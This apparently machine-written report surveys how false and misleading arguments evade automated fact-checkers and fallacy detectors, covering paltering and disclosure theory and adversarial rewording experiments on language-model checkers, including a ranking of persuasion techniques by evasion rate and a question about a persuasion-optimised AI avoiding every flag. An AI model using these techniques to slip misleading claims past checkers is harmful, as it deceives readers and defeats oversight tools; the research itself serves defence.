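# How false and misleading arguments evade automated fact-checkers and fallacy detectors

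## What automated checkers examine and what counts as evading them

In this report, a *fact-checker* is a program that finds evidence about a claim and judges whether the claim is true; people who do the same work are *human fact-checkers*. A *fallacy detector* is a program that reports whether an argument contains faulty reasoning, and often which type. Either program can attach a *flag*, which is any automatic warning. *Evasion* means getting false, fallacious or misleading content past these programs without a flag.

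Such software is in demand because claims spread faster than people can check them. Guo, Schlichtkrull and Vlachos (2021), in *A Survey on Automated Fact-Checking*, estimate that a professional needs several hours or even days to check a single claim. *AI-Generated Disinformation in the UK* (2026) describes how Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, and similar outlets use detection tools to find checkable claims in news, politics and social media, and people then decide which ones to investigate.

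*SoK* (Kekatos, Nestoridis and colleagues, 2026), a review of 121 works, identifies nine stages in human fact-checking and finds that two are largely missing from automated systems. One is correcting verdicts that have already been published. The other is clarifying a vague claim by establishing which period, population and measure it refers to. Without this second stage, people have an opportunity to evade automated checkers by keeping their claims vague.

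### One claim through the pipeline

In a presidential debate in September 2020, Donald Trump said of manufacturing, "I brought back 700,000 jobs", and added that Obama and Biden had brought back nothing. PolitiFact, a US fact-checking organisation, rated the statement false. An automated checker would process the same statement in four stages.

*Claim detection* picks out the sentences worth checking from a transcript or a stream of posts. One common test is whether the public would care if the sentence is true, which includes a COVID-19 case count but excludes "water is wet". Another is whether evidence could exist, which rules out claims about when a stranger woke up this morning or whether cubist art is beautiful. Trump's job figures pass both tests. A sentence that fails gets no verdict, so a falsehood phrased as an opinion may never reach the later stages. Working systems often also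 compare sentences with claims that human fact-checkers have already settled, although, as Kekatos and colleagues point out, the field has no stated criterion for when two wordings make the same claim.

*Evidence retrieval* searches for passages that bear on the claim, here the job statistics for the two presidencies. Most systems treat their source as reliable, whether it is Wikipedia or search engine results. *Show Me the Work* (2025) cites a content analysis in which only 31% of the papers whose goal was to automate fact-checking included this stage. Without evidence, a checker can judge a claim only by its wording, which an attacker controls.

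*Verdict prediction* compares the claim with the passages and picks a label. Manufacturing had gained about 450,000 jobs under Trump before the pandemic, which contradicts the 700,000. It had gained 916,000 under Obama and Biden, which contradicts "nothing", but only if one starts counting at the recovery from the Great Recession, so even this fairly plain case required a judgement about the fair starting point. Current systems usually use a language model to read the evidence, according to *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026). The usual labels are *supported*, *refuted* and *not enough evidence*. Guo and colleagues prefer "supported" and "refuted" to "true" and "false" because in many cases the system never assesses the evidence itself.

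*Justification* gives the reader a reason for the verdict, as highlighted passages, a logical derivation or a written explanation. The explanation can be plausible without reflecting how the model reached its verdict, so it offers limited protection against a wrong verdict.

### Three other designs

The pipeline suits a single sentence. For a long text, the dominant method is to split it up first and check the pieces. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, introduced the version that most later systems extend. It breaks a text into *atomic facts*, short statements that each carry one piece of information, and compares each with a chosen source such as Wikipedia:

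score = (atomic facts that the source supports) ÷ (all atomic facts in the text)

A biography with 30 atomic facts, 27 of them supported, scores 0.9. Every fact counts equally, so a wrong birth year lowers the score as much as an invented crime. The score measures precision but not recall, so leaving out an awkward fact doesn't lower it. Splitting a sentence into facts can also remove a qualification. *TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) gives the example of a sentence that puts France's population at 64.5 million, "excluding overseas departments". One existing system turns the population figure into a separate fact without the exclusion, and a checker may then compare it with a total that includes those departments.

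Fallacy detectors examine the step from premises to conclusion. A fallacy is a defective pattern of reasoning that tends to mislead. Formal fallacies break the rules of logical structure, while informal ones depend on meaning and context. *Beyond Logical Forms* (Papadopulos, Alam and Da San Martino, 2026) mainly uses LOGIC, a collection of 2,449 short examples sorted into 13 types of fallacy. Its classifier is a language model that receives an argument and a list of types and returns one type. Given only the names of the types, OpenAI's o4-mini (a 2025 model) classified 61.7% of the test arguments correctly. Adding abstract patterns, in which placeholders replace the particular content, raised accuracy to 72.2%. However, every example in LOGIC contains a fallacy, so accuracy on it is little evidence of whether the classifier would wrongly label a sound argument as fallacious.

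In the remaining design, a language model judges the quality of the whole argument. In *Argument Quality Assessment with Large Language Models* (2026), the model compares arguments two at a time. A Bradley–Terry model then ranks them by assigning each a strength, so that the stronger argument in any pair is more likely to win. This kind of judge can take account of order, emphasis and omission, which a list of atomic facts leaves out. Someone must still decide how low an argument has to rank before the software flags it.

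### What an evader tries to get through

The simplest way to try to evade a checker is to reword a false claim. Thorne and Vlachos (2019), in *Adversarial attacks against Fact Extraction and VERification*, give an example about the film *Bullitt*, which Peter Yates directed and Phillip D'Antoni produced. The claim "Bullitt is a movie directed by Phillip D'Antoni" is false, and it is still false when reworded to say that there is a movie directed by D'Antoni and that its name is *Bullitt*. The evidence contradicts both versions, so a checker that refutes one and accepts the other has made a mistake.

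A speaker can also hide a bad inference by leaving one of its premises unsaid. In one argument from LOGIC, the speaker passes every exam when wearing a certain necklace and concludes that the necklace causes the passes. Suppose the speaker says only, "I've worn this necklace to every exam and I haven't failed one yet. Make of that what you will." The exam record may be perfectly accurate. *Missci* (2024), a dataset of misrepresented science, describes the structure of such arguments: the accurate premises do not entail the false claim on their own, but they do when combined with a fallacious premise. Here the fallacious premise is that things which occur together cause one another, and the speaker omits it, along with the "therefore" and the "causes" that might have revealed it. A fact-checker could confirm the exam results and find no error, while a fallacy detector would have to supply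 the missing premise before it could flag it.

The hardest target to recognize is a false impression created by true statements. Chan, Gaizauskas and Zhao (2026), in *Logical Soundness is not a Reliable Criterion for Neurosymbolic Fact-Checking with LLMs*, give the example "John had a fight with Marilyn and decided to break up with her." Most readers infer that the fight came first and contributed to the decision. If John had already decided before the fight, the sentence misleads them even though both of its claims are true.

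A claim-level checker splits the sentence into two atomic facts, finds that the source supports both, and gives it a perfect score of 2 out of 2. Neither fact contains the false part, that the fight led to the break-up. Formal logic misses it too, because it treats "A and B" as equivalent to "B and A", whereas a reader infers a sequence and often a cause. Better evidence or a larger model would not change the score, because the source does support both facts. To catch the problem, software would have to work out what a reader will infer and then check that inference.

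The same thing happens in longer texts. Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2025), in *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts*, give the example of a story in which Mike's violence comes before Amy's break-up with him and her outing with another man. If the outing comes first, the same events suggest that she provoked him.

Omission is a partial exception. *Beware of deception* (2023) gives the example of a headline saying that electronic gadgets are mandatory for an electronic census, without mentioning that the government will supply them. A checker that searches widely could find the missing fact. *AVeriTeC* (Schlichtkrull, Guo and Vlachos, 2023), a dataset of 4,568 real claims, includes a verdict for such cases. This verdict, *conflicting evidence/cherry-picking*, covers technically true claims that mislead by leaving out important context. But Pavlíček and colleagues report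 that no system in the second public competition on the dataset scored above 0.1 on that class.

### How researchers measure evasion

The standard measure is the *attack success rate*. Leite, Razuvayevskaya and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Based Adversarial Persuasion Attacks on Fact-Checking Systems*, start from the claims that a checker judges correctly in their original wording. Call that set C. Then:

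attack success rate = (claims in C that the checker misjudges after rewording) ÷ (all claims in C)

Suppose a checker judges 900 of 1,000 claims correctly, and rewording makes it misjudge 90 of those 900. The attack success rate is 90/900, or 10%. The 100 claims the checker originally misjudged are excluded because the attack didn't cause those errors.

The rate has two versions. *Evasion* counts false claims that the checker now labels true. *Sabotage* counts true claims that it now labels false, which is useful to someone who wants to discredit an accurate report. A large drop in overall accuracy can consist mostly of sabotage, as it did in some of the tests by Leite and colleagues. Their tests allow only two verdicts, true and false. A deployed checker can also return *not enough evidence*, and a false claim given that verdict may also go unflagged.

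An attacker's success depends heavily on what they know about the checker. A *blind attacker* rewords a claim without seeing how the checker responds. An *oracle attacker* sees the checker's scores for many rewordings and keeps the most damaging one. The oracle attacker's advantage comes partly from having many tries. If each of 15 rewordings had an independent 5% chance of fooling the checker, at least one would succeed for 54% of claims. Oracle results are therefore a worst case, and how realistic they are depends on whether an attacker can query the checker, or a close copy, as often as they like.

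Results also depend on what evidence the checker is given. In tests with *gold evidence*, researchers give it the correct passages, so any error comes from the verdict stage. In claim-only tests, they give it no evidence. Neither test measures whether rewording a claim has made the search for evidence worse. Researchers measure that with Recall@k, the share of the gold evidence that appears among the first k results. A checker that is rarely evaded when given gold evidence may therefore be evaded much more often when it has to search for itself.

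Evasion rates mean little without the rate of *false alarms*, which are flags on content that is true and soundly argued. A checker that flags everything is impossible to evade but useless. *Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users* (2026) includes a test of GPT-5.4 mini, a small OpenAI model, on claims that PolitiFact had already rated. At the chosen threshold, the model recognised 92.3% of the false or mostly false claims but only 52.2% of the true or mostly true ones. If one claim in ten on a platform were false, a checker with those rates would raise more than four false alarms for every correct flag. An operator would presumably loosen the threshold to reduce false alarms, but more false claims would then get through.

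Finally, a rewording counts as an attack only if the claim remains false. If the *Bullitt* claim is changed to "Bullitt is not a movie directed by Phillip D'Antoni", it becomes true, and a checker is right to accept it. Thorne and Vlachos describe a competition in which reviewers rejected rewordings with wrong labels or bad grammar, and the organisers multiplied each attacker's score by the share of submissions they accepted. Liu, Abuadbba and colleagues (2025) explain in *Adversarial Attacks Against Automated Fact-Checking* that grammar matters because failures on garbled text may reflect sensitivity to noise rather than weak reasoning.

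Persuasive rewording makes it harder to ensure that a false claim stays false, because a vaguer version may be true or impossible to check. Leite and colleagues had annotators judge 690 rewordings against the gold evidence without seeing the originals. They then dropped the 8 of their 23 persuasion techniques that preserved the original label in 80% of cases or fewer. This is a serious check, but 30 examples per technique is a fairly small sample.

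### The question in three parts

Could a capable AI, optimised to persuade, reliably avoid every automated flag and still mislead its readers? To avoid every flag, a text must get past all four designs together. A fact-checker is unlikely to flag a text made of true statements, but a model that judges the whole argument may still flag it, and a change that gets the text past one checker may cause another to flag it. To do this reliably, the AI must succeed across many texts, against checkers whose scores it may never see. If it got each false claim through nine times in ten, and the outcomes were independent, it would get a text with ten such claims through only about 35% of the time. Whether the text still misleads depends on what people believe after reading it. No checker's score can establish that, and the edits that remove the flags may also remove whatever made the text persuasive.

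## Theory of misleading people with true statements

*Paltering* is the deliberate use of true statements to create a false impression. Philosophers of language explain how such statements mislead, and economists study whether they would still mislead a reader who knows that the speaker is choosing what to reveal. If this knowledge always kept readers from being misled, and most readers had it, a *truth constraint*, a rule that a persuader may use only accurate claims, would be enough to prevent deception.

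### How a true sentence conveys a false one

Grice (1975), in *Logic and Conversation*, distinguished what a speaker says from what the speaker implies by saying it, which he called an *implicature*. In his example, someone asks how a friend is getting on in his job at a bank, and is told that he likes his colleagues and hasn't been to prison yet. The speaker hasn't said that the friend is dishonest, but the listener wonders why anyone would mention prison, and may conclude that the friend is the type to steal.

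Grice's explanation is that people expect one another to cooperate in conversation by saying what they believe and have evidence for, giving as much information as is needed, and being relevant, clear and orderly. Listeners rely on these expectations to fill in what the speaker leaves out. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Implicature*, Alan asks Barb whether she is going to Paul's party, and she answers that she has to work. Her answer would be irrelevant unless work kept her away, so Alan concludes that she isn't going. If Barb does have to work but intends to go anyway, she has told Alan the truth and misled him.

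A speaker can mislead by exploiting any of these expectations. "Some athletes smoke" suggests that not all of them do, because a speaker who knew that all did would normally say so. The sentence about John's fight with Marilyn and his decision to leave her can mislead because listeners expect people to tell events in order.

Some implicatures can be identified from the wording. In "The queen is English and therefore brave", the word "therefore" implies that English people are brave. "Ravel, a Spaniard, wrote Spanish-style music" includes a falsehood in a passing phrase, since Ravel was French. A careful reader could find both problems by examining the sentences alone. Barb's answer, however, implies something about the party only because of what Alan asked. If he had asked what she was doing that day, the same words would have implied nothing about a party. A speaker can also cancel this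 kind of implicature. Adding "indeed, all do" after "some athletes smoke" cancels the implication that not all of them do. Finding a false implication of this kind therefore requires knowing what question the audience had in mind, and the speaker can always deny having meant the implication.

Grice's theory has weaknesses as the basis for a detection procedure. The reasoning that leads from "some" to "not all" should also lead from "some" to "not several", yet hardly anyone draws that conclusion. The theory is therefore better at explaining an implicature that people have already noticed than at predicting which ones a sentence will produce. It also assumes that speakers cooperate, which is doubtful in a dispute. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a defendant who, when a prosecutor asks whether he was in the bank on the day of the robbery, answers that he took his mother to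 the hospital that day. Nobody supposes that he is trying to help the prosecutor, but the jury may still hear a denial. Listeners can draw an implicature even when they know that the speaker has an interest in the outcome.

### What a truth constraint forbids

While he was president, Bill Clinton said of himself and Monica Lewinsky, "There is no improper relationship." If the relationship had ended by then, the present-tense sentence was true, although it suggested that there had never been one. Jennifer Saul's *Lying, Misleading, and What is Said* (2012) examines the boundary between lying and misleading. According to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Saul holds that people lie when they say something they believe to be false while believing they are vouching for its truth, so slips of the tongue and figures of speech don't count as lies.

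This definition depends on what a speaker has *said*. Saul lets context add to what is said only where the sentence would otherwise be neither true nor false. Most listeners who hear "Billy went to the top of the Empire State Building and jumped" assume that he jumped off the edge. But the sentence can be true without that addition, because he may have jumped up and down on the viewing platform. Someone who uses it to report a suicide that never happened is therefore misleading people but not lying. "Dave's had enough" is neither true nor false until one knows what he has had enough of, so context does add to what is said. On Saul's account, a nurse who says it about a patient's heart medicine, knowing that the patient needs more, is lying even if nobody has used the word "medicine".

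A truth constraint has the same problems. It rules out the statement about Billy's jump only if the person enforcing it reads sentences as an ordinary listener would, rather than narrowly, and then somebody must decide what an ordinary listener would add to the literal meaning.

Philosophers also disagree about whether the distinction between lying and misleading matters morally. Saul argues that misleading someone is not, in general, better than lying to them. One defence of the distinction is that listeners are responsible for their own inferences, but Saul replies that a mugger is no less guilty when the victim was careless. The reviewer doubts the comparison because a misled listener has to form the false belief, whereas a mugging victim need do nothing. Leth (2022), in *Lying and Misleading in Context*, sees no good conceptual, empirical or moral reason to draw the distinction. Even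 if Leth is right about the morals, the distinction matters in practice for a fact-checker that compares only what a speaker said with the evidence.

### What a sceptical reader infers from silence

Suppose a shop sells closed boxes that can hold up to 100 apples, and only the seller knows how many are in each. The law forbids false labels but allows vague labels or none. One might expect the seller to leave a nearly empty box unlabelled and let buyers assume it holds an average number.

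Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, uses boxes of apples to explain why withholding information fails to mislead buyers. A seller with 100 apples will say so, because buyers pay most for a full box. Buyers therefore know that an unlabelled box holds fewer than 100. A seller with 99 now has the best box that might go unlabelled, and would lose money if buyers confused it with worse ones, so that seller labels it too. The same argument applies at 98, at 97 and so on, until buyers assume that any unlabelled box is empty. A vague label doesn't help the seller either. Buyers take "at least six" to mean exactly six, because a seller with seven would have written "at least seven". Economists call this process *unravelling*, and it happens even if the seller has no competitors.

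Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, proves a more general version. A salesman holds several pieces of data, x, about a product of unknown quality θ. He may report them precisely, vaguely or not at all, but never falsely. Call his report r(x). He can always choose to reveal everything, so he never picks a report that leaves the buyer expecting lower quality than the full data would:

E[θ | r(x)] ≥ E[θ | x], for every x

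A buyer who understands how the salesman chooses his reports can't be too optimistic on average, so the two sides of this inequality have the same average over all possible data. Since one side is never below the other, they must be equal in every case (apart from cases with zero probability). The salesman's report therefore leaves the buyer exactly as hopeful as the full data would have.

This proof depends on demanding conditions. Buyers must be able to verify each statement at no cost. They must know what the seller wants, that the seller has the information, and what the seller could have shown, and they must then draw the right inference. Milgrom notes that his buyer can in effect verify the statement "I have reported everything I know," which few readers can do for anything they read. If real readers and speakers met these conditions, nobody could mislead by selection, and a law that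 forced sellers to disclose would add nothing to a law against lying.

Unravelling fails without that ability. If some salesmen have no data, a salesman with bad data can stay silent and be mistaken for one of them. Silence should still make the buyer somewhat suspicious, but the buyer no longer has reason to assume the worst.

### Three favourable studies out of ten

This example, with invented numbers, shows how much the reader's knowledge matters. A treatment has a 50% chance of working. Each study independently favours it with probability 0.7 if it works and 0.3 if it doesn't. A company runs ten studies, three of which favour the treatment, and publishes an accurate account of those three without mentioning the other seven.

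A reader who takes the three studies for the whole record multiplies the odds by 0.7/0.3 for each:

(0.7/0.3)³ ≈ 12.7 to 1, or a probability of about 93% that the treatment works

The seven unfavourable studies each multiply the odds by 0.3/0.7, so the full record gives:

(0.7/0.3)³ × (0.3/0.7)⁷ = (0.3/0.7)⁴ ≈ 0.034 to 1, or a probability of about 3%

Every statement the company made is true, but the credulous reader's estimate is off by 90 percentage points. In an example of unravelling, a sceptic who knows that the company ran ten studies and could have published them all infers that the missing seven were unfavourable and estimates 3%.

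Now suppose the sceptic doesn't know how many studies there were, and thinks three and ten equally likely. Three favourable results out of three would be good evidence that the treatment works, while three out of ten would be strong evidence that it doesn't. A sceptic who weighs both possibilities correctly puts the probability that the treatment works at about 55%.

Limited space has a similar effect, even if the reader knows there were ten studies. Milgrom considers a buyer who can take in only k of the salesman's N pieces of data, and shows that in one equilibrium the salesman reports the k most favourable. If the company has room for three studies and shows three favourable ones, the reader learns only that at least three of the ten were favourable. This is almost certain if the treatment works, but it also has probability 0.62 if the treatment doesn't work. A reader who reasons correctly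 therefore ends up about 62% confident that the treatment works.

The sceptic, at 62%, and the credulous reader, at 93%, are both badly wrong about this treatment. A company whose ten studies were all favourable would also have room for only three, and the sceptic would still be at 62%, which would then be far too low. The sceptic's errors cancel out over many treatments, but the credulous reader's don't, because companies select favourable studies and this reader never corrects for it.

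A seller can use up a reader's limited attention without hiding anything. *Manipulation By Mislaid Priorities* gives the example of a food made with both whole-grain and white flour. The packaging can highlight the whole grain and make the white flour harder to find. This tactic can harm even rational buyers who know about it, because looking for the less prominent information still takes time.

Limits on checking create a further opening. In the economists Jacob Glazer and Ariel Rubinstein's *On Optimal Rules of Persuasion* (2004), a speaker makes a request whose merit depends on two facts, and the listener can check only one of them. Suppose each fact has a value anywhere between 0 and 1, all values being equally likely, and the listener wants to grant the request only if the values add up to at least 1. The speaker picks the fact to be checked, and naturally picks the higher value. If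 the listener grants the request whenever that value is at least t, the probability of a wrong decision is:

(1 − t)² + (2t − 1)²/2

The first term covers bad requests that the listener grants, and the second covers good requests that the listener refuses. The total reaches its minimum of 1/6 at t = 2/3. At this threshold, the listener grants a request with values 0.7 and 0.1 after confirming a true statement, but refuses one with values 0.6 and 0.6. With a stricter threshold, the listener would grant fewer bad requests but refuse more good ones. Prover-verifier games, which researchers have used to train language models, also pit a persuader against a judge with limited means of checking.

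### Choosing which evidence to produce

In all these cases the evidence already exists and the speaker decides how much of it to show. A persuader may also be able to choose what evidence to produce. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) models a persuader who cannot lie or hide anything, and finds that the persuader can still benefit.

In their example, a prosecutor wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. The judge wants to convict the guilty and acquit the innocent, so she convicts if the probability of guilt is at least 0.5. (At exactly 0.5 she is indifferent and, by assumption, does what the prosecutor prefers.) Both initially put the probability of guilt at 0.3. The prosecutor decides whom to subpoena and which forensic tests to order, and he must by law report the full outcome. The judge knows which investigation he chose and why.

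With no investigation, the judge always acquits. With a perfect one, she convicts the 30% who are guilty. The prosecutor does best with an investigation that incriminates every guilty defendant and also 3/7 of the innocent ones. Out of 100 defendants, it incriminates all 30 guilty and 30 of the 70 innocent, and it clears the other 40. After an incriminating result, the probability of guilt is:

30 / (30 + 30) = 0.5

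This is just enough to convict. The judge therefore convicts 60 defendants in 100, although she knows that only 30 in 100 are guilty.

Her beliefs are always reasonable. She correctly thinks that an incriminated defendant has an even chance of being guilty, and the average probability of guilt she assigns over all the cases is still 0.3. The prosecutor has only arranged for her belief in a defendant's guilt to reach her threshold for convicting as often as possible. The investigation also doesn't make her right more often. Without it, she would acquit everyone and be right in 70 cases out of 100. With it, she is still right in 70, because she convicts all 30 guilty defendants and acquits 40 innocent ones.

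Kamenica and Gentzkow show that a persuader gains whenever the audience wouldn't already do what the persuader wants and a small change in belief wouldn't alter what it does. Yes-or-no decisions such as verdicts, votes and purchases often meet both conditions. If the audience's response changes in strict proportion to its belief, the persuader gains nothing, because the persuader can't shift the average belief of an audience that reasons correctly.

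The model's weakness as a description of ordinary persuasion is that the prosecutor commits himself in advance and can't hide a disappointing result. A lobby group that commissions a study from independent researchers may be in a similar position if it can't stop them from publishing. A writer who reads twenty studies and cites four has no such constraint, so the disclosure games fit that case better.

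*Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (Cheng and You, 2025) turned this theory into a test and a training method. One language model, the sender, writes messages meant to raise another model's support for a debatable claim, measured on a scale from 1 to 7. DeepSeek-R1, a model from early 2025, raised the support of a small Llama model, the receiver, by an average of 0.23 points with a single message and 1.27 points over three rounds. Cheng and You then trained a sender with only 3 billion parameters by rewarding it for the change in the receiver's stance. Its average gain over three rounds rose from 0.21 to 0.38 points. The trained sender also did better with two receivers that were not used in its training.

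These results are weaker evidence about persuasion using only true statements than the theory might suggest. Cheng and You describe their framework as being about truthful persuasion, but the reward depends only on the receiver's final stance, so it doesn't penalise false messages. The sender also knows the true state when it writes, whereas Kamenica and Gentzkow's prosecutor must choose a procedure before anyone knows the result. The choice of receiver also mattered more than the training did. Against a Mistral model, the untrained sender already gained 1.34 points over three rounds, and training raised this to 1.67. Forty-five people reviewed transcripts and generally found the Llama receiver's changes of stance reasonable, but that doesn't establish that the same messages would persuade people, which would need experiments with human readers.

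### Whether readers are sceptical enough

Unravelling happens only if readers assume the worst about what they aren't shown. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested this in a simple laboratory game between a sender with private information and a receiver who must act without it. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information, which in theory should gain them nothing. But many receivers were not suspicious enough of silence unless they received repeated feedback. The senders seem to have understood this. How much they withheld was closely related to what they expected receivers to do, and their expectations were accurate on average.

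The need for feedback is probably the most important part of this result. Someone who buys apples every week finds out what was in the unlabelled boxes, but a reader of an article about a medical treatment or a foreign war may never find out what the writer left out, and so has little chance to learn how suspicious to be.

Revealing a little can also make a speaker look more open than they are. The experiment in *Disclosure and Conditional Reasoning* let senders disclose two attributes instead of one. Senders revealed more unfavourable information as a result, because they expected that disclosing only one attribute would make receivers more suspicious about the other. Receivers did not become more suspicious, so the senders revealed more than they needed to. A persuader with a better model of its audience would presumably reveal less.

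*The Selective Disclosure of Evidence* (Farina, Fréchette and colleagues, 2026) reports the laboratory game closest to the ten-study example. A sender picks verifiable evidence from a larger pool, and the design separates the effect of selecting what to show from the effect of concealing the rest. The results confirm the theory's main qualitative predictions. This is evidence that the models correctly predict the direction in which people respond, though readers can still respond too little.

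### What opposing speakers change

A reader who doesn't think of the seven missing studies can still learn about them from someone else. Grossman regards it as fairly obvious that when entry into a market is free, good sellers reveal their quality so that buyers don't confuse them with bad ones. In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (1986), Paul Milgrom and John Roberts consider several interested parties who try to influence one decision-maker with verifiable information. Competition alone doesn't generally protect a decision-maker who is unsophisticated or poorly informed. But if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed, the decision-maker may need little or no sophistication, because each side wants to reveal what the other would like to omit. In the ten-study example, a rival company with access to the full record would publish the seven unfavourable studies, and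 even the credulous reader would then arrive at 3%.

This protection fails if the rival lacks the evidence, doesn't find it worthwhile to publish, or doesn't reach the same reader. Kartik, Lee and Suen (2019), in *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games*, analyse what happens when disclosing evidence is burdensome for the speaker. Under some conditions, each speaker then reveals less if others are expected to reveal more, and adding another speaker can leave the audience worse off. If concealing evidence is burdensome instead, openness on one side encourages openness on the other. Penalising concealment may therefore do more good than adding speakers to a debate in which evidence is burdensome to present.

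Attacking an opponent's omissions is not a reliable remedy either. Fluet and Lanzi, in *Adversarial disclosure with cross-examination*, model a court in which two opposed parties gather evidence and choose what to disclose. They then let each party question the other to persuade the court that its opponent has withheld something relevant. Without suitable safeguards, this cross-examination makes the court's decisions worse.

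### When true statements are enough to mislead

A persuader who never says anything false can still mislead a careful reader about a particular case if the reader doesn't know what evidence exists, can't take in or check all of it, or depends on the persuader to decide what evidence to gather. If such readers understand how the persuader selects evidence, they will be too optimistic about some cases and too pessimistic about others, but their beliefs won't shift in the persuader's favour on average, although their decisions may still do so.

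A persuader can shift a large audience's beliefs in one direction only if readers underestimate how selective the persuader has been and no well-informed opponent reaches them. Jin and colleagues' experiment suggests that many people underestimate this selectivity when they get no feedback. An article by an unfamiliar writer on an unfamiliar subject comes close to meeting all the conditions, since its readers seldom know how many studies the writer found.

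## Tests in which false claims are reworded for a fact-checker with fixed evidence

Since 2019, researchers have measured how often false claims can be worded to get past a fact-checker, mostly by rewording claims while keeping the evidence fixed. The checker either searches a frozen copy of Wikipedia or receives the gold evidence. Its errors therefore come from the wording, whereas errors by fact-checkers with live search can also come from what is on the web that day.

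### Early attacks

Most of these experiments use FEVER, a collection of short claims that annotators wrote from Wikipedia and sorted under the usual three labels. In 2019, its creators held a contest in which some teams built fact-checkers, other teams wrote claims to defeat them, and the builders could then repair their systems. *The Second Fact Extraction and VERification (FEVER2.0) Shared Task* (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2019) reports that all eight systems did worse on the attackers' claims than on ordinary ones. A system scored a point only if it returned both the right label and the right evidence. The best system on ordinary claims scored 68.5% on those and 35.8% on the attackers' claims.

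Wrong verdicts caused only some of these losses. Nine of the attackers' claims were paraphrases that used vocabulary from unrelated texts. On average, the systems labelled 43% of these correctly, but no system found the right evidence for any of them. The systems did worse on the 24 claims that required date arithmetic across several articles, labelling an average of 24% correctly. Both samples are too small to give precise figures, but the results suggest that finding evidence was a weak stage.

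Kim, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *How Robust are Fact Checking Systems on Colloquial Claims?*, found the same weakness with everyday speech. They trained a dialogue model to turn FEVER claims into conversational remarks. A claim about an album's record label, for example, now began with "I remember the Celine Dion album titled Unison". One standard retriever found 90.0% of the right documents for the original claims but only 72.2% for the conversational versions. Even fillers such as "yeah" and "you know" caused some of this drop. The remarks weren't written to deceive, so a persuader who writes in a chatty style may make evidence harder to find without trying to.

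Other researchers attack general misinformation classifiers, which label a text without searching for evidence. The BODEGA benchmark and the robustness task at the CheckThat! 2024 competition both test such attacks. Liu and colleagues exclude attacks on general text classifiers from their survey because such classifiers lack the full fact-checking pipeline.

### Persuasive rewording

Leite and colleagues tested whether propaganda techniques also defeat checkers. They used Qwen2.5-7B, a small language model from 2024, to rewrite claims with each of the 15 techniques that had passed their label check, including slogans, appeals to popularity and vague wording. The claims came from FEVER and from FEVEROUS, a related dataset whose claims are about three times as long and whose evidence includes tables and lists. They then had three checkers label each version true or false. The checkers were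 RoBERTa, a text classifier from 2019, and the language models Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B. They had trained all three on the two datasets.

The table shows the checkers' accuracy, in per cent, when they had the gold evidence. The blind attacker picks a technique at random, and the oracle attacker chooses from 15 versions of each claim. Replacing words with synonyms was the most effective of six ordinary attacks the researchers ran for comparison.

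| Checker and dataset | Original wording | Synonyms | Persuasion, blind | Persuasion, oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, FEVER | 94.3 | 84.5 | 76.4 | 16.4 |
| RoBERTa, FEVEROUS | 89.4 | 85.7 | 72.6 | 25.0 |
| Llama-3-8B, FEVER | 90.3 | 81.5 | 76.1 | 12.7 |
| Llama-3-8B, FEVEROUS | 85.0 | 82.1 | 76.5 | 35.4 |
| Mistral-7B, FEVER | 91.4 | 83.3 | 76.0 | 15.0 |
| Mistral-7B, FEVEROUS | 88.6 | 86.4 | 76.5 | 21.6 |

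Guessing would give about 50%, so the oracle attacker makes all three checkers do worse than chance.

Without evidence, the checkers correctly labelled 81–84% of FEVER claims and 62–65% of FEVEROUS claims before the attacks. The blind attacker reduced these figures to 62–68% and 52–58%, and the oracle attacker reduced both to 4.4% or less. Liu and colleagues explain that checkers can label many FEVER claims correctly without evidence because certain phrases, such as "did not", tend to go with certain labels. When other researchers built test pairs that cancelled this link, accuracy fell below 60%.

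Leite and colleagues counted evasion and sabotage separately for RoBERTa. With gold evidence, the blind attacker achieved evasion for 7.0% of false claims on FEVER and 3.9% on FEVEROUS, compared with 30.6% and 31.8% without evidence. The oracle attacker achieved it for 75.9% and 43.4% with gold evidence, and for more than 99% without it.

Sabotage was much more common. With gold evidence, the blind attacker got RoBERTa to label 39.2% of true FEVER claims and 44.9% of true FEVEROUS claims as false, and the oracle attacker did this to nearly all of them. Blind sabotage was harder without gold evidence, with rates of only 21.7% and 29.9%. It seems that the checker tends to answer "false" when persuasive wording no longer closely matches the evidence.

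This tendency protects well against evasion but produces many false positives. An operator using such a checker would stop over 90% of randomly reworded false claims, but would also flag about two in five persuasively phrased true claims, which make up much of what people post online.

### Which techniques work when the checker has evidence

Eight of the 15 techniques evaded RoBERTa less than 5% of the time on both datasets when it had gold evidence. They include name-calling, guilt by association, casting doubt, accusations of hypocrisy, whataboutism and red herrings. Several of these work fairly well on a checker that has no evidence. On FEVEROUS, for instance, casting doubt evaded RoBERTa 27% of the time without evidence and 3% with it. These techniques add words around the claim but leave the false part unchanged, so the evidence still contradicts it.

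Vague wording, which Leite and colleagues call obfuscation, worked best overall, with evasion rates of 38% on FEVER and 15% on FEVEROUS. Repetition was second on FEVER at 25% and reached 10% on FEVEROUS. Slogans had the highest rate on FEVEROUS, 18%, but only 7% on FEVER. Appeals to group pride and to popularity reached between 5% and 10%. Appeals to values and to authority exceeded 5% only on FEVER.

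The blind rate of 7.0% is an average over all these techniques, so it describes an attacker who knows neither the research nor the checker. An attacker who had read the results would use vague wording every time and would evade RoBERTa for 38% of false FEVER claims without seeing any of its scores.

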